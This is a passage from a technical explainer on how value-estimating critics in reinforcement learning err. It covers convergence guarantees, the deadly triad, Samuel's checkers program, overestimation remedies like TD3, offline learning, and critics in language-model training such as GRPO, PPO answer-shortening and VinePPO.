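The strongest guarantee applies to a critic that stores a separate estimate for each state. If the policy stays fixed, the learner keeps visiting every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, bootstrapped estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. With a small constant step size, they converge on average. Both results hold for any initial estimates, so enough visits would correct the critic's estimate for the empty side room in the first section.

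The next case is a linear critic, whose estimate is a weighted sum of features of the state. It usually can't represent the true values exactly, so the question is how close it gets. For a task without an end, and with updates on the policy's own stream of experience, Sutton and Barto give the bound

mean squared error after convergence ≤ 1/(1−γ) × lowest mean squared error possible

These averages weight each state by how often the policy visits it. Monte Carlo learning reaches the lowest possible error in the limit. With γ = 0.99, the bootstrapped critic's mean squared error could be up to 100 times as large, so its typical error could be up to ten times as large. In an experiment on a random walk over 1,000 states, with a critic that gave one shared value to each block of 100 states, the bootstrapped estimates ended up further from the true values than the Monte Carlo ones.

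An actor-critic system usually falls outside both guarantees because they assume a fixed policy, and the actor keeps changing its policy. Modern critics are also mostly nonlinear networks, and Sutton and Barto note that bootstrapping diverges in some contrived nonlinear cases.

### Prediction errors without any reward

Even a linear critic can fail badly if its updates don't follow the policy's own pattern of visits. Sutton and Barto show this with two states whose estimates share a single weight. The first state has the estimate w and the second has 2w. The first state offers only one action, which leads to the second state with a reward of 0. The error on that step is

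δ = 0 + γ·2w − w = (2γ − 1)w

The first estimate changes one for one with w, so the update is

w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w = [1 + α(2γ − 1)]w

If γ is greater than 0.5, the factor in brackets is greater than 1. Every update raises the first estimate to close the gap with the second, but it raises the second by twice as much, so the gap widens. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows by 8 percent with each update. Starting from 1, it reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates, and δ grows from 0.8 to about 1,760. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

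The critic thus produces larger and larger positive prediction errors although no reward has ever occurred. Estimates that started at zero would stay at zero, as in the first section's corridor without reward. But engineers normally start a neural network with random weights, so its first estimates are rarely all zero.

The growth stops if the learner also updates on what comes after the second state. Suppose the episode ends after that state, again with no reward. That step has δ = 0 − 2w, and because the second estimate changes by 2 for every unit of w, the update changes w by −4αw. For a small step size, the two steps together change w by about α(2γ − 5)w. When w is positive, this change is negative for every γ up to 1, so w shrinks toward 0, the correct value.

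When a critic learns from its own policy's experience, every visit to the second state is followed by a step out of it. An inflated estimate can then survive only if the next state has an even higher one, and Sutton and Barto point out that this can't continue forever, so the estimate must eventually be corrected. With data from a different policy, the step out may be an action that the policy under evaluation would never take. The learner then makes no update on that step, so nothing corrects the estimate.

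These two states are only a fragment of a task, but Baird's counterexample is a complete one. It has seven states and eight weights, and every reward is zero, so a critic with all its weights at zero would be exactly right. The weights still grow without limit for any positive step size, even if the learner replaces random samples with exact averages and updates all the states at once. If the updates instead follow the policy's own distribution of visits, the critic converges.

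Sutton and Barto call the combination that makes this possible the "deadly triad":

- function approximation, which lets an update for one state change the estimates for others
- bootstrapping
- off-policy training, meaning training on a different distribution of steps from the one the evaluated policy produces

Removing any one of them fixes the two-state example. With a table, raising the first state's estimate would not change the second's. With Monte Carlo targets and an episode that ends without reward, the first state's target would be its actual return of 0. With the policy's own data, the update for the step out of the second state would pull w back down.

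PPO and the one-step actor-critic method largely avoid the third ingredient because they train on recent experience from the current policy. DDPG and SAC have all three, since they normally train their critics on stored older experience. The triad makes divergence possible but not certain, and both methods often work well. Engineers commonly compute the target from a copy of the critic that they refresh only occasionally, so the target stays fixed between refreshes. This would not help in the two-state example. If the copy has weight w̄, the first estimate settles at 2γw̄, and each refresh multiplies the copy's weight by 2γ, which is again more than 1 whenever γ is above 0.5.

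### What ties a critic to reward

Bootstrapping makes successive estimates consistent, but consistent estimates can be unrelated to reward. On steps with no reward and no discounting, the condition V(s) = r + γV(s′) becomes V(s) = V(s′), which any constant satisfies.

Something outside the predictions has to determine which consistent set of estimates is right. According to Sutton and Barto, the rewards do this, together with either discounting or a fixed value for the end of an episode. In the corridor, the reward at the exit and the fixed value of 0 after it determine V(s3), which determines V(s2), which determines V(s1). Because reward reaches each estimate through a series of steps, the learner has to keep updating on every step. In the example with w and 2w, it never updated on the step out of the second state.

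Arthur Samuel ran into this problem in the 1950s with his checkers program, which Sutton describes as the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method. According to *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), the program scored a board with a weighted sum of 16 features, which it chose from a list of 38, plus a separate term for piece advantage. To choose a move, it looked several moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backward, assuming each side would pick its best move.

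The learning player, which Samuel called Alpha, saved its score for the board at each move. At its next move, it compared the saved score with a new one it computed by looking ahead from the current board. Samuel called the difference "delta". If the new score was higher, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in favor of the earlier position, and if it was lower, Alpha did the reverse.

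Samuel saw that this was circular, because the only measure of performance available during play was the scoring formula that the process was supposed to improve. He relied on looking ahead to make the later score more trustworthy, and argued that a perfect version of the procedure would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game. In a footnote, he pointed out a fallacy in this argument. The program might keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then agree perfectly from one move to the next but be useless for playing checkers.

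His remedy was to always include the piece-advantage term and not let the program alter it. He described the term's sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the machine's task. With the sign reversed, the program played "give-away" checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving its pieces away. Piece advantage was a proxy for winning because the two usually go together, but a player wins at checkers by leaving the opponent unable to move.

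Sutton and Barto doubt that the remedy was enough. The program could still have arrived at a constant score by setting its adjustable weights to cancel the fixed term. For that, some combination of the other features would have to rise and fall with piece advantage. This is plausible, since Samuel himself called his list of features redundant.

Samuel's program also had another link to winning. Alpha trained against a second player, Beta, which used a fixed scoring formula throughout each game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when a game stopped early, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after a set number of these, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero. The results of games therefore influenced which formulas survived, so Sutton and Barto's statement that Samuel's method included no rewards is true only of the update after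 each move. This was a weak check, because it tested a whole formula at a time and only against a similar opponent. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it, so that one lucky win would not be enough.

Samuel thought resetting the largest weight freed the program from local peaks, where any small change makes play worse. Sutton and Barto suggest it may instead have freed the program from scoring formulas that were consistent but had little to do with winning. Samuel's results don't show which explanation is right.

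Samuel also had trouble with moving targets. Early versions of his program compared each new score with an old one computed before the latest weight change, and the weights oscillated. He compared this to the instability that long delays cause in an electrical feedback circuit, and fixed it by recomputing the saved score after each change. Bad play by opponents also misled the program, because a blunder raised the later score even if the program had not underestimated the earlier position. He therefore made smaller corrections when delta was positive.

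In a first series of 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made several changes to the procedure and found a second series much more stable. Alpha won 18 of its first 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel concluded that the program could learn to play a better-than-average game, so its scores evidently tracked winning to a useful degree. But after 28 games it still hadn't learned to win a certain ending with two kings against one.

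Later versions of Samuel's program took more guidance from outside the program. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel reported an improved form of "book learning", which used records of games between strong players. He also replaced the weighted sum with "signature tables", which recorded how combinations of features related to good play. In 1965, the world champion beat the program in all four games they played by mail and drew one hurried game in person.

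Samuel's draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), explains that book learning adjusted the program toward the recorded moves on the assumption that they were the best available, and that this greatly sped up learning. But his hopes for the signature tables were "never realized". Even players below master level found the program's weaknesses and steered it into positions it played very badly.

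### Two quantities called "TD error"

Samuel's delta is an ancestor of today's TD error, a name that has become ambiguous in deep learning. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, distinguish two quantities. The "explicit" error is the familiar δ, the target minus the prediction, which deep-learning systems usually average over a batch of examples. The "implicit" error is the amount by which the update actually changed the prediction for s, divided by the step size:

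δ_implicit = [V_new(s) − V_old(s)] / α

With a table, the implicit and explicit errors are equal, because the update moves V(s) by exactly αδ. With a linear critic updated on one example at a time, the implicit error is the explicit error multiplied by the squared length of the state's feature vector. The two errors are therefore equal for the state with estimate w, whose only feature is 1, but for the state with estimate 2w, whose only feature is 2, the implicit error is four times the explicit one. Batches add another difference, because errors on other examples also change V(s).

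Rojas and Lee measured the gap in two tasks. On a simulated pendulum, it was larger for a network with two hidden layers and batch updates than for a linear critic without batches. On the Atari game Breakout, it was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million. In both tasks, the gap shrank as learning stabilized.

They trace the implicit reading to Sutton's original description of the TD error as a difference between successive predictions. But Sutton's rule compares forecasts from two successive observations, such as Monday's and Tuesday's, using the same weights for both. This difference is the explicit error when there is no intermediate reward and no discounting. The implicit error compares forecasts for the same state before and after an update, and is better understood as a separate quantity.

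The distinction matters most when an algorithm also uses the TD error for another calculation. Some methods seek the highest average reward per step and use the TD error to update a running estimate of that average. On Breakout, Rojas and Lee found that the explicit error could make this estimate diverge, while the implicit error kept it much more stable. They add that the instability may have other causes. With a related method on Pong, both versions were stable, but the implicit one scored higher.

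In an actor-critic method, using the implicit error as the advantage estimate did slightly better than using the usual δ over eight runs on a simulated running robot. The argument for using it is that an upward revision of V(s) means the action turned out better than predicted. This works for one example at a time, but not necessarily for a batch. If a batch contains two different actions from the same state, both get the same implicit error, because a state-value critic has only one estimate for that state to revise. The actor then can't learn from that pair which action was better. A slight gain on one task is little reason to replace the ordinary δ in an actor's update.

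## Errors in the critic and what they do to the policy

A critic can be wrong for several reasons, and the cause of an error largely determines how long it lasts.

| Cause of the error | Does more training correct it? |
|---|---|
| Too few visits to a state | Yes, as long as the visits continue |
| A policy that changes faster than the critic | Yes, once the policy settles or the critic gets more updates |
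| States that the critic cannot tell apart | No, unless it gets better inputs or a more flexible network |
| Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates | Only as far as the noise itself shrinks |
| Guesses about actions never tried | Only if the learner tries them |

The causes often combine, and in the divergent cases of the previous section, training makes the error grow.

### An error that corrects itself

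Suppose action a leads to a state worth 1, which the critic values correctly, and action b leads to a state worth 0.8, which the critic values at 1.3. Neither step brings a reward, and there is no discounting. If the actor picks each action half the time and the critic's estimate for the starting state is the average of the two, 1.15, then δ is −0.15 for a and +0.15 for b. With correct estimates, δ would be +0.1 for a and −0.1 for b, so the critic's error causes a one-step learner to strengthen the worse action.

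But choosing b takes the learner to the overvalued state, where it observes the actual outcome. Suppose the episode always ends there with a reward of 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate after n visits is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. The estimate is 1.015 after eight visits and 0.994 after nine. From then on a ranks higher, although the critic still overvalues b's state by 0.19 after the ninth visit.

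The actor still has to unlearn the preference for b that it built up in the meantime. If p is the probability of choosing b, the average update to the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 this update is about 25 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so an actor that almost always chooses b recovers slowly.

When the critic overestimates a state's value, the actor visits that state more often, and those visits correct the estimate. An underestimate can last longer because it leads the actor away from the state. If the critic underestimated the state that action a leads to, valuing it at 0.5, and correctly valued b's at 0.8, the actor would learn to avoid a, and the error could last as long as the actor rarely explored.

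Overestimates can also last. Suppose a time limit ends every episode on arrival in the state that b leads to, and the learner uses the critic's estimate for that state in place of the rewards that would have followed. The learner never updates on a step out of that state, so the estimate stays at 1.3 and the actor keeps strengthening b.

Correction also fails if b's state shares its features with better states. Suppose the critic has a single estimate for b's state, worth 0.8, and a group of states worth 1.4, and b's state accounts for one in six visits to the whole set. The shared estimate settles at (0.8 + 5 × 1.4)/6 = 1.3, and more visits in the same proportion won't change it. If the actor chooses b more often, the estimate falls, but it drops below 1 only when b's state makes up more than two thirds of the visits. By then the critic undervalues the better states by 0.4, which can distort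 other decisions.

Better inputs can help the critic tell such states apart. *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), a method for training humanoid robots, gives the critic information from the simulator that the actor doesn't get. Extra information would not help a critic whose network is too simple to represent the values, like the one-layer critic in Anderson's pole-balancing experiments.

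### A critic that lags behind its policy

As a policy improves, the true values rise and the critic's estimates lag behind them. If a state's value rises by 0.01 between visits and the step size is 0.1, the estimate settles about 0.1 below the true value. The gap closes only when the policy stops changing.

Like any constant error, a lag in the critic's estimates that is the same in every state does harm only where an action can end the episode. For example, if a walking robot's episode ends when it falls, estimates that are too low bias the actor toward falling, though this bias is small when λ is near 1.

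In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the accuracy of critics used to train simulated walking robots with PPO and with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an earlier method that also limits each change to the policy. The critics fit their training targets closely, even on steps they had not trained on, but their estimates on those steps differed from the true values by about 50 percent. Each target was the previous critic's estimate plus an advantage estimate with λ = 0.95, so a network could match the targets without matching the true values. On the steps used for training, the estimates were also close to the actual returns, which suggests that the critics had partly memorized recent outcomes.

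These critics nevertheless made a large difference to learning. With the usual 2,000 or so steps per update, the gradient was only slightly less noisy with the critic as a baseline than with no baseline. A much more accurate baseline, fitted to five million steps, reduced the noise far more. Agents trained with no baseline still earned little more than a tenth of the reward of those trained with the ordinary critic. Ilyas and colleagues left open why such a small reduction in noise helped so much.

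Later work suggests that better-fitted critics help further. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, searched among randomly altered copies of the critic for one that fit better, and obtained higher returns on common control tasks. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, gave the critic of a plain policy-gradient learner more updates and left the policy update unchanged. Such a learner normally updates its critic once per batch of experience, while PPO with their default settings updates its critic 320 times. With 50 or more critic updates per batch, the plain learner matched PPO on three simulated robots and beat it on two more complex ones, Ant and Humanoid.

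Wang and colleagues attribute this to the critic's lag. In chaotic systems, such as many simulated robots, changing the policy's parameters by a small amount x can change the true value on the order of x^α, with α below 1. A change of size x in the critic's parameters changes its output only in proportion to x. With α = 0.5, ignoring constants, a change of 0.0001 would shift the true value by 0.01 but the critic's estimate by only 0.0001.

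In their experiments, the critic's error fluctuated around zero after enough updates. But they measured the error only at the start of episodes, and as a signed difference, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel. That makes it an easier test than the one that gave 50 percent. The experiments show that a better-fitted critic improves learning on control tasks, but they don't show that such critics are now accurate everywhere.

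Slowing the actor down can also reduce the lag. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) derives an upper bound on the critic's error and shows that keeping successive policies close together can reduce that error.

### Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates

Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each has independent normal noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54, because the highest estimate usually has a large positive error. With 100 actions, the average is about 2.51.

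If the actions differ in value, the noise also leads to worse choices. Suppose the true values of the ten actions have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the noise. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, twice the average true value of the action it belongs to, which is 1.09. The best of the ten actions is worth 1.54 on average, so choosing the action with the highest estimate loses an average of 0.45.

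Q-learning, a method that learns action values without a separate actor, puts this highest estimate into its training targets:

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

Each target is then too high on average, and bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states. In an endless task with no rewards, ten equal actions in every state, γ = 0.99 and fresh noise of this kind at each update, every true value is 0, but the estimates rise until Q = 0.99(Q + 1.54), or about 152. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, a 2025 paper on combining the two kinds of target, reports a simulation with zero-mean noise in which targets based on the maximum made learning faster, but the estimates settled above the correct values.

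Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a main reason why Q-learning with neural networks often failed. For n equally good actions with errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, they showed that the average overestimate in a single target is

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

When the only reward is 1 at a distant goal, neighboring states differ little in value, so even small overestimates can put them in the wrong order. In one worst-case analysis, errors must stay below 0.0095, under one percent of the reward, for a path of 60 steps with five actions per state. In the same study's simulated robot task, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, even though no return could exceed 1.

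They expected the bias to fade in systems that store ever more examples, since the noise can shrink toward zero. A network of fixed size would probably keep some error however long it trained. They also recommended a λ above 0, which puts more actual reward into the targets.

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), Van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and the noise in the two sets is independent, the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0, so the bias disappears. In other cases the method can underestimate. If two actions have true values of 1 and 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the first set picks the worse action about 24 percent of the time. The second set's estimate of the chosen action then averages 0.76, below the correct maximum of 1.

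### An actor that climbs its critic

The actors in DDPG and SAC move toward whatever the critic scores highly, without comparing a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this can also cause overestimation. They compare two small policy updates of the same length, one along the slope of the critic and one along the slope of the true value. The update along the critic's slope raises the critic's score at least as much as the other update does, but raises the true value no more. So if the critic doesn't, on average, underestimate the policy produced by following the true value, it can't underestimate the policy produced by following the critic either, and it will usually overestimate it.

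The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic scores highly, and a score can be high because the action is good or because the critic has overestimated it. Ordinary training therefore leads the actor to the critic's mistakes. Because the actor trains on stored states, its preferred action can change in many of them before the learner revisits any. Meanwhile, the critic uses the overvalued actions in its next targets, which can spread the error to earlier states.

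Fujimoto and colleagues measured this on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They compared DDPG's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes under the current policy, and found clear overestimation. Their remedy was to train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ min[Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)]

In the example with ten equal actions, if the first critic chooses the action and the second has independent noise, the lower of their two estimates averages about −0.05. If both critics make identical errors, the average stays at 1.54. Real critics fall between these two cases because they learn from the same data and targets.

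They called the full method TD3. It also adds noise to the target action, so that a narrow peak in the critic's output has less influence, and updates the actor only once for every two critic updates. They then replaced only the lower-of-two rule and measured the average return over ten runs:

| How the target uses the critics | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower of two critics | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
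| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning with two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double estimate from a delayed copy | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

The lower-of-two rule made a large difference on three of the robots but not on HalfCheetah. The delayed copy barely reduced overestimation, because an actor-critic policy changes so slowly that the critic and its copy gave nearly the same estimates.

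Another of their experiments showed that the actor contributes to the instability. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged whether its target network changed quickly or slowly. When the policy was learning from the critic at the same time, a fast-changing target network made the estimates diverge.

The rule tends to underestimate values instead of overestimating them. Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation much less harmful because the policy avoids undervalued actions and so doesn't spread the error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly explains that underestimation may slow improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor toward actions that only look valuable. But an actor that avoids an undervalued action also loses the chance to discover its real value.

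More recent results suggest that the best remedy for overestimation depends on the rest of the system. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 versions of SAC on 14 tasks. Layer normalization, a general technique that rescales the signals inside a network, reduced overestimation more than methods designed to do so. Performance improved when such general techniques replaced the rule of using the lower of two critics' estimates, although layer normalization did poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks.

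Work on humanoid robots fits this pattern. *FastTD3* (Seo and colleagues, 2025), which did not use layer normalization, found that taking the lower of two critics' estimates generally worked better than averaging them. Later the same year, *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) added layer normalization and found that averaging worked better. Some work still uses the lower estimate, including the humanoid experiments in *QF3* (2026).

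Other systems still seem to need some protection against overestimation. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes a critic that predicts a range of possible returns and discards the highest ones when it computes targets. Without this step, performance dropped substantially.

*A Geometric Approach to Soft Actor-Critic with Zonotopes for Locomotion Learning* (Roditis, Filntisis and Maragos, 2026) reports how often critics' estimates exceeded the actual returns. On Hopper, where Fujimoto and colleagues had found clear overestimation in DDPG, the critics almost never overestimated in TD3, SAC or two other methods. One of those two was Roditis and colleagues' own version of SAC, which lowers its estimates more when its two critics disagree.

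Fewer overestimates did not always mean a better policy. On Humanoid, another method overestimated more often than the proposed method but earned a higher return. On Ant, the proposed method's critic had the largest average error of the five methods, yet its policy earned the highest return. An error shared by all actions doesn't affect the choice between them. Some of the measured error may also arise because SAC critics predict reward plus a bonus for randomness, while the measured returns included only reward.

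### Learning from stored data alone

A learner restricted to a fixed dataset cannot make the nine visits that corrected the estimate in the first example. To compute a target, it must estimate the value of the action its current policy would take in the next state. If that action isn't in the data, the estimate is a guess that can't be checked against the data.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for a critic's errors on actions missing from its data. They proved that, when the critic has a separate entry for each state and action, Q-learning on a fixed dataset finds the best policy for a different task. In that task, every untried action ends the episode and gives its initial estimate as a reward. If action b never appears in the data and its estimate starts at 1.3, the learned policy is the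 one that would be best if b ended the episode with a reward of 1.3.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" reports three tests of DDPG on Hopper data collected by another agent. The first dataset contained everything that agent recorded over a million steps of noisy exploration, and the second contained a million steps from a trained expert. In the third test, two DDPG agents learned from the same growing dataset, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it. The agent that couldn't act did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. Both agents had the same algorithm and data, so the difference came from whether an agent's own choices were tried in the environment.

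Even when the stored data came from an expert, the learner soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar trouble on Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on stored data did worse than the policy that had produced the data. When a learner can act, overestimating an unfamiliar action may even be useful, because it leads the learner to try the action and correct the estimate.

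Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's solution was to limit the learner to actions similar to those in the dataset. Conservative Q-learning, a later method, instead trains the critic to give low values to actions outside the data. *A Tutorial* (2025), a guide to the theory of learning from stored data, concludes that learners often need some such pessimism when the data cover only some of the possible states and actions.

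*B3C* (2025), a method for several agents learning together, keeps the policy close to the data and caps the critic's estimate in each target at the best return in the dataset. If that return were 1, the cap would lower the estimate for b's state from 1.3 to 1, the same as for a's. If it were 1.5, the cap would have no effect, and the learner would still prefer b.

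## Critics in the training of language models

A language model in training can write new answers to any prompt, and it can restart from the middle of an answer and finish it differently. Researchers can therefore measure how good a half-written answer is, and developers can often train without a critic.

### Scoring a half-written answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Reward is normally 0 until the answer ends. Then either a rule checks the result, or a reward model or another language model scores the answer. Developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1, so a token's distance from the end doesn't reduce the reward's weight.

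The critic is usually a second language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. After every token, it estimates the value of the answer so far. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the true value of a partial answer is the probability that the current policy will finish it correctly.

Suppose the policy solves a problem 40 percent of the time. In one attempt it finds a key step that raises its chance of success to 90 percent, and it then answers correctly. The table shows the advantage estimate for each part of that answer, assuming an exact critic. The last column shows the estimate from GRPO, which has no critic, when 4 in 10 sampled answers are correct.

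| Part of the answer | Chance of success, before and after | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 0.4, 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Key step | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Routine algebra | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Final answer | 0.9, then a reward of 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

At λ = 0, only the last part's signal includes the reward, while at λ = 1 the signal for every part includes it. If the final answer had been wrong, the key step would have received −0.4 at λ = 1. After the key step, the final answer is wrong one time in ten, so the step's average signal at λ = 1 is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as at λ = 0.

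The group average also gives the key step 0.5 on average, and it gives the routine algebra the same amount, although the algebra did not change the chance of success. Any other token that left the chance of success at 0.9 would also get 0.5, so the excess acts as a baseline and cancels. GRPO's equal credit for every token is therefore noisy but not wrong on average.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

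In its usual form, GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores. For an answer with reward r, every token receives

Â = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the group contributes nothing to the update. Including an answer's own score in the mean shrinks the average update slightly, multiplying it by 1 − 1/G for G answers, but Wei and colleagues show that it doesn't change the update's direction. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the direction, because it changes the relative weight of different prompts. With 16 answers, the standard deviation is 0.24 if one is right and 0.5 if eight are, so the division roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder prompt. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.

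*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, gives two reasons why methods without a critic have become the default for language models. Developers can sample many answers to a prompt without costly outside interaction, and a critic is typically as large as the model, which doubles the memory needed.

### How current systems use critics

According to the same survey, existing actor-critic methods for language models "exclusively use the critic for variance reduction". DDPG and SAC train the actor to increase the critic's output, which gives the actor the most direct way to exploit the critic's mistakes. None of the language-model methods does this. It would require computing gradients through a very large critic, and versions of SAC for discrete actions assume far fewer choices than a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

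However, the survey's phrase describes some of these methods too favorably. Its category includes PPO with λ = 0.95, but a critic does more than reduce variance unless λ = 1.

Some recent systems set both γ and λ to 1. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters this way to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. The reward, given at the last token, was the number of automatic checks that the finished work passed, divided by 20. The model attempted each task only once per update, so there was no group of attempts to compare, and the critic was the only baseline. Success on the 89 test tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4 to 64.0 percent.

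They judged the critic by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of (return − estimate) divided by the variance of the return. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative if subtracting the estimate increases the variance. A critic without pretraining started at −33.6, so subtracting its estimates made the variance almost 35 times as large. A critic pretrained on a separate set of tasks never went below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also had different tasks and rewards, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

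Better predictions did not always improve the policy. In runs with a smaller model, a faster critic reached positive explained variance at step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat. Yang, Shi and colleagues concluded that the tasks and the reward were the problem, since a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward doesn't measure.

They had also tried GRPO on the same tasks with the same reward. The model solved 46 of the 89 test tasks at both step 10 and step 20. They attribute the lack of improvement to groups in which every attempt failed and to the resources needed to repeat very long tasks. Two checkpoints are too few to rule out later improvement.

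### A critic that shortened answers

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), PPO failed on math problems that require long reasoning, with the common setup of λ = 0.95 and a critic that started as a copy of a reward model. As soon as training began, answers became much shorter and test scores fell. The reward came from a rule that checked the final answer and was unlikely to favor any length, so Yuan and colleagues looked for the cause in the advantages. They found that the earlier a token came in the answer, the more its advantage was overestimated.

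The reward model had learned to score only finished answers, and it tended to score an unfinished answer lower the more of it was missing. When it was used as a critic, its estimates therefore rose as the answer grew, whether or not the reasoning improved. Each rise counts as a positive prediction error, and more of these errors follow early tokens than late ones.

Estimates that are too low push the policy toward ending the episode, as they would with a walking robot. Suppose an answer has a 50 percent chance of being right whether the policy stops now or writes more, but the critic assigns a value of 0.2 to all unfinished text. For a one-step learner, stopping has an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and continuing has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so the policy learns to stop.

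The collapse is good evidence that a critic's errors can redirect a language model, since the policy moved toward short answers even though the reward wasn't higher for them. It also earned less reward. Yuan and colleagues fixed the critic's initial error by freezing the policy and training the critic on actual returns until its predictions converged.

They also found a fault in the critic's targets. With λ = 0.95, the weight of the final reward in a token's target is 0.95 to the power of the token's distance from the end. At 1,000 tokens that is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions. They therefore used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and kept 0.95 for the actor. With fixes for both faults, the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

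Yuan and colleagues write that using an arbitrary value function in this way adds no bias to the policy gradient. But their derivation removes only the estimate for the current state. Their method makes the estimates for later states more accurate, but with the actor's λ at 0.95, errors in those estimates still reach the actor.

### Estimates that miss the important steps

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how well critics judge individual steps of reasoning. They estimated the value of a partial answer by sampling several continuations from the policy and taking the share that ended correctly. Most steps made little or no difference to the chance of success, but a few made a large difference. The critic ranked alternative next steps barely better than random guessing.

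The remedy was to replace the critic with these sampled values during training. The estimates are noisy. With 25 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.1, which is larger than the real effect of most steps. But the errors average out to zero, so the average update is right even with a single continuation per state. On two sets of math problems, the method did better than PPO and GRPO. Each round of training generally took longer, but the method reached the other methods' best scores in as little as a third of the time.

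In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the sampled values often jumped or dropped sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. They called this "value flattening". It also occurred in FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. As the researchers enlarged the grid without changing the training setup, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate.

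They suggest two causes. When reward comes only at the end and λ = 1, every token in an answer has the same target R. The average squared error over the T tokens then splits into two parts, where v̄ is the critic's mean estimate for the answer:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. The other suggested cause is that neighboring states share nearly all their text, so training on them changes the network's weights in nearly the same way, and their estimates move together.

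The flattening must also depend on how a network learns from limited data, because the penalty alone can't explain it. Averaged over enough answers, the squared error is still lowest when every estimate equals the true value, even if the true values vary a lot.

Li and colleagues trained the critic on three widely separated positions in each answer. This reduced its error by 36 percent at a point 30 percent of the way through the answer, by 11 percent at 60 percent and by 21 percent at 90 percent. The policies also improved for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

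The harm from flattening depends on λ. At λ = 1, a completely flat critic is about as useful as GRPO's group average, because it supplies one baseline for the whole answer. At λ = 0.95, it would produce no prediction error until the reward arrived, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the early steps of a long answer.

### Critics that reason before they score

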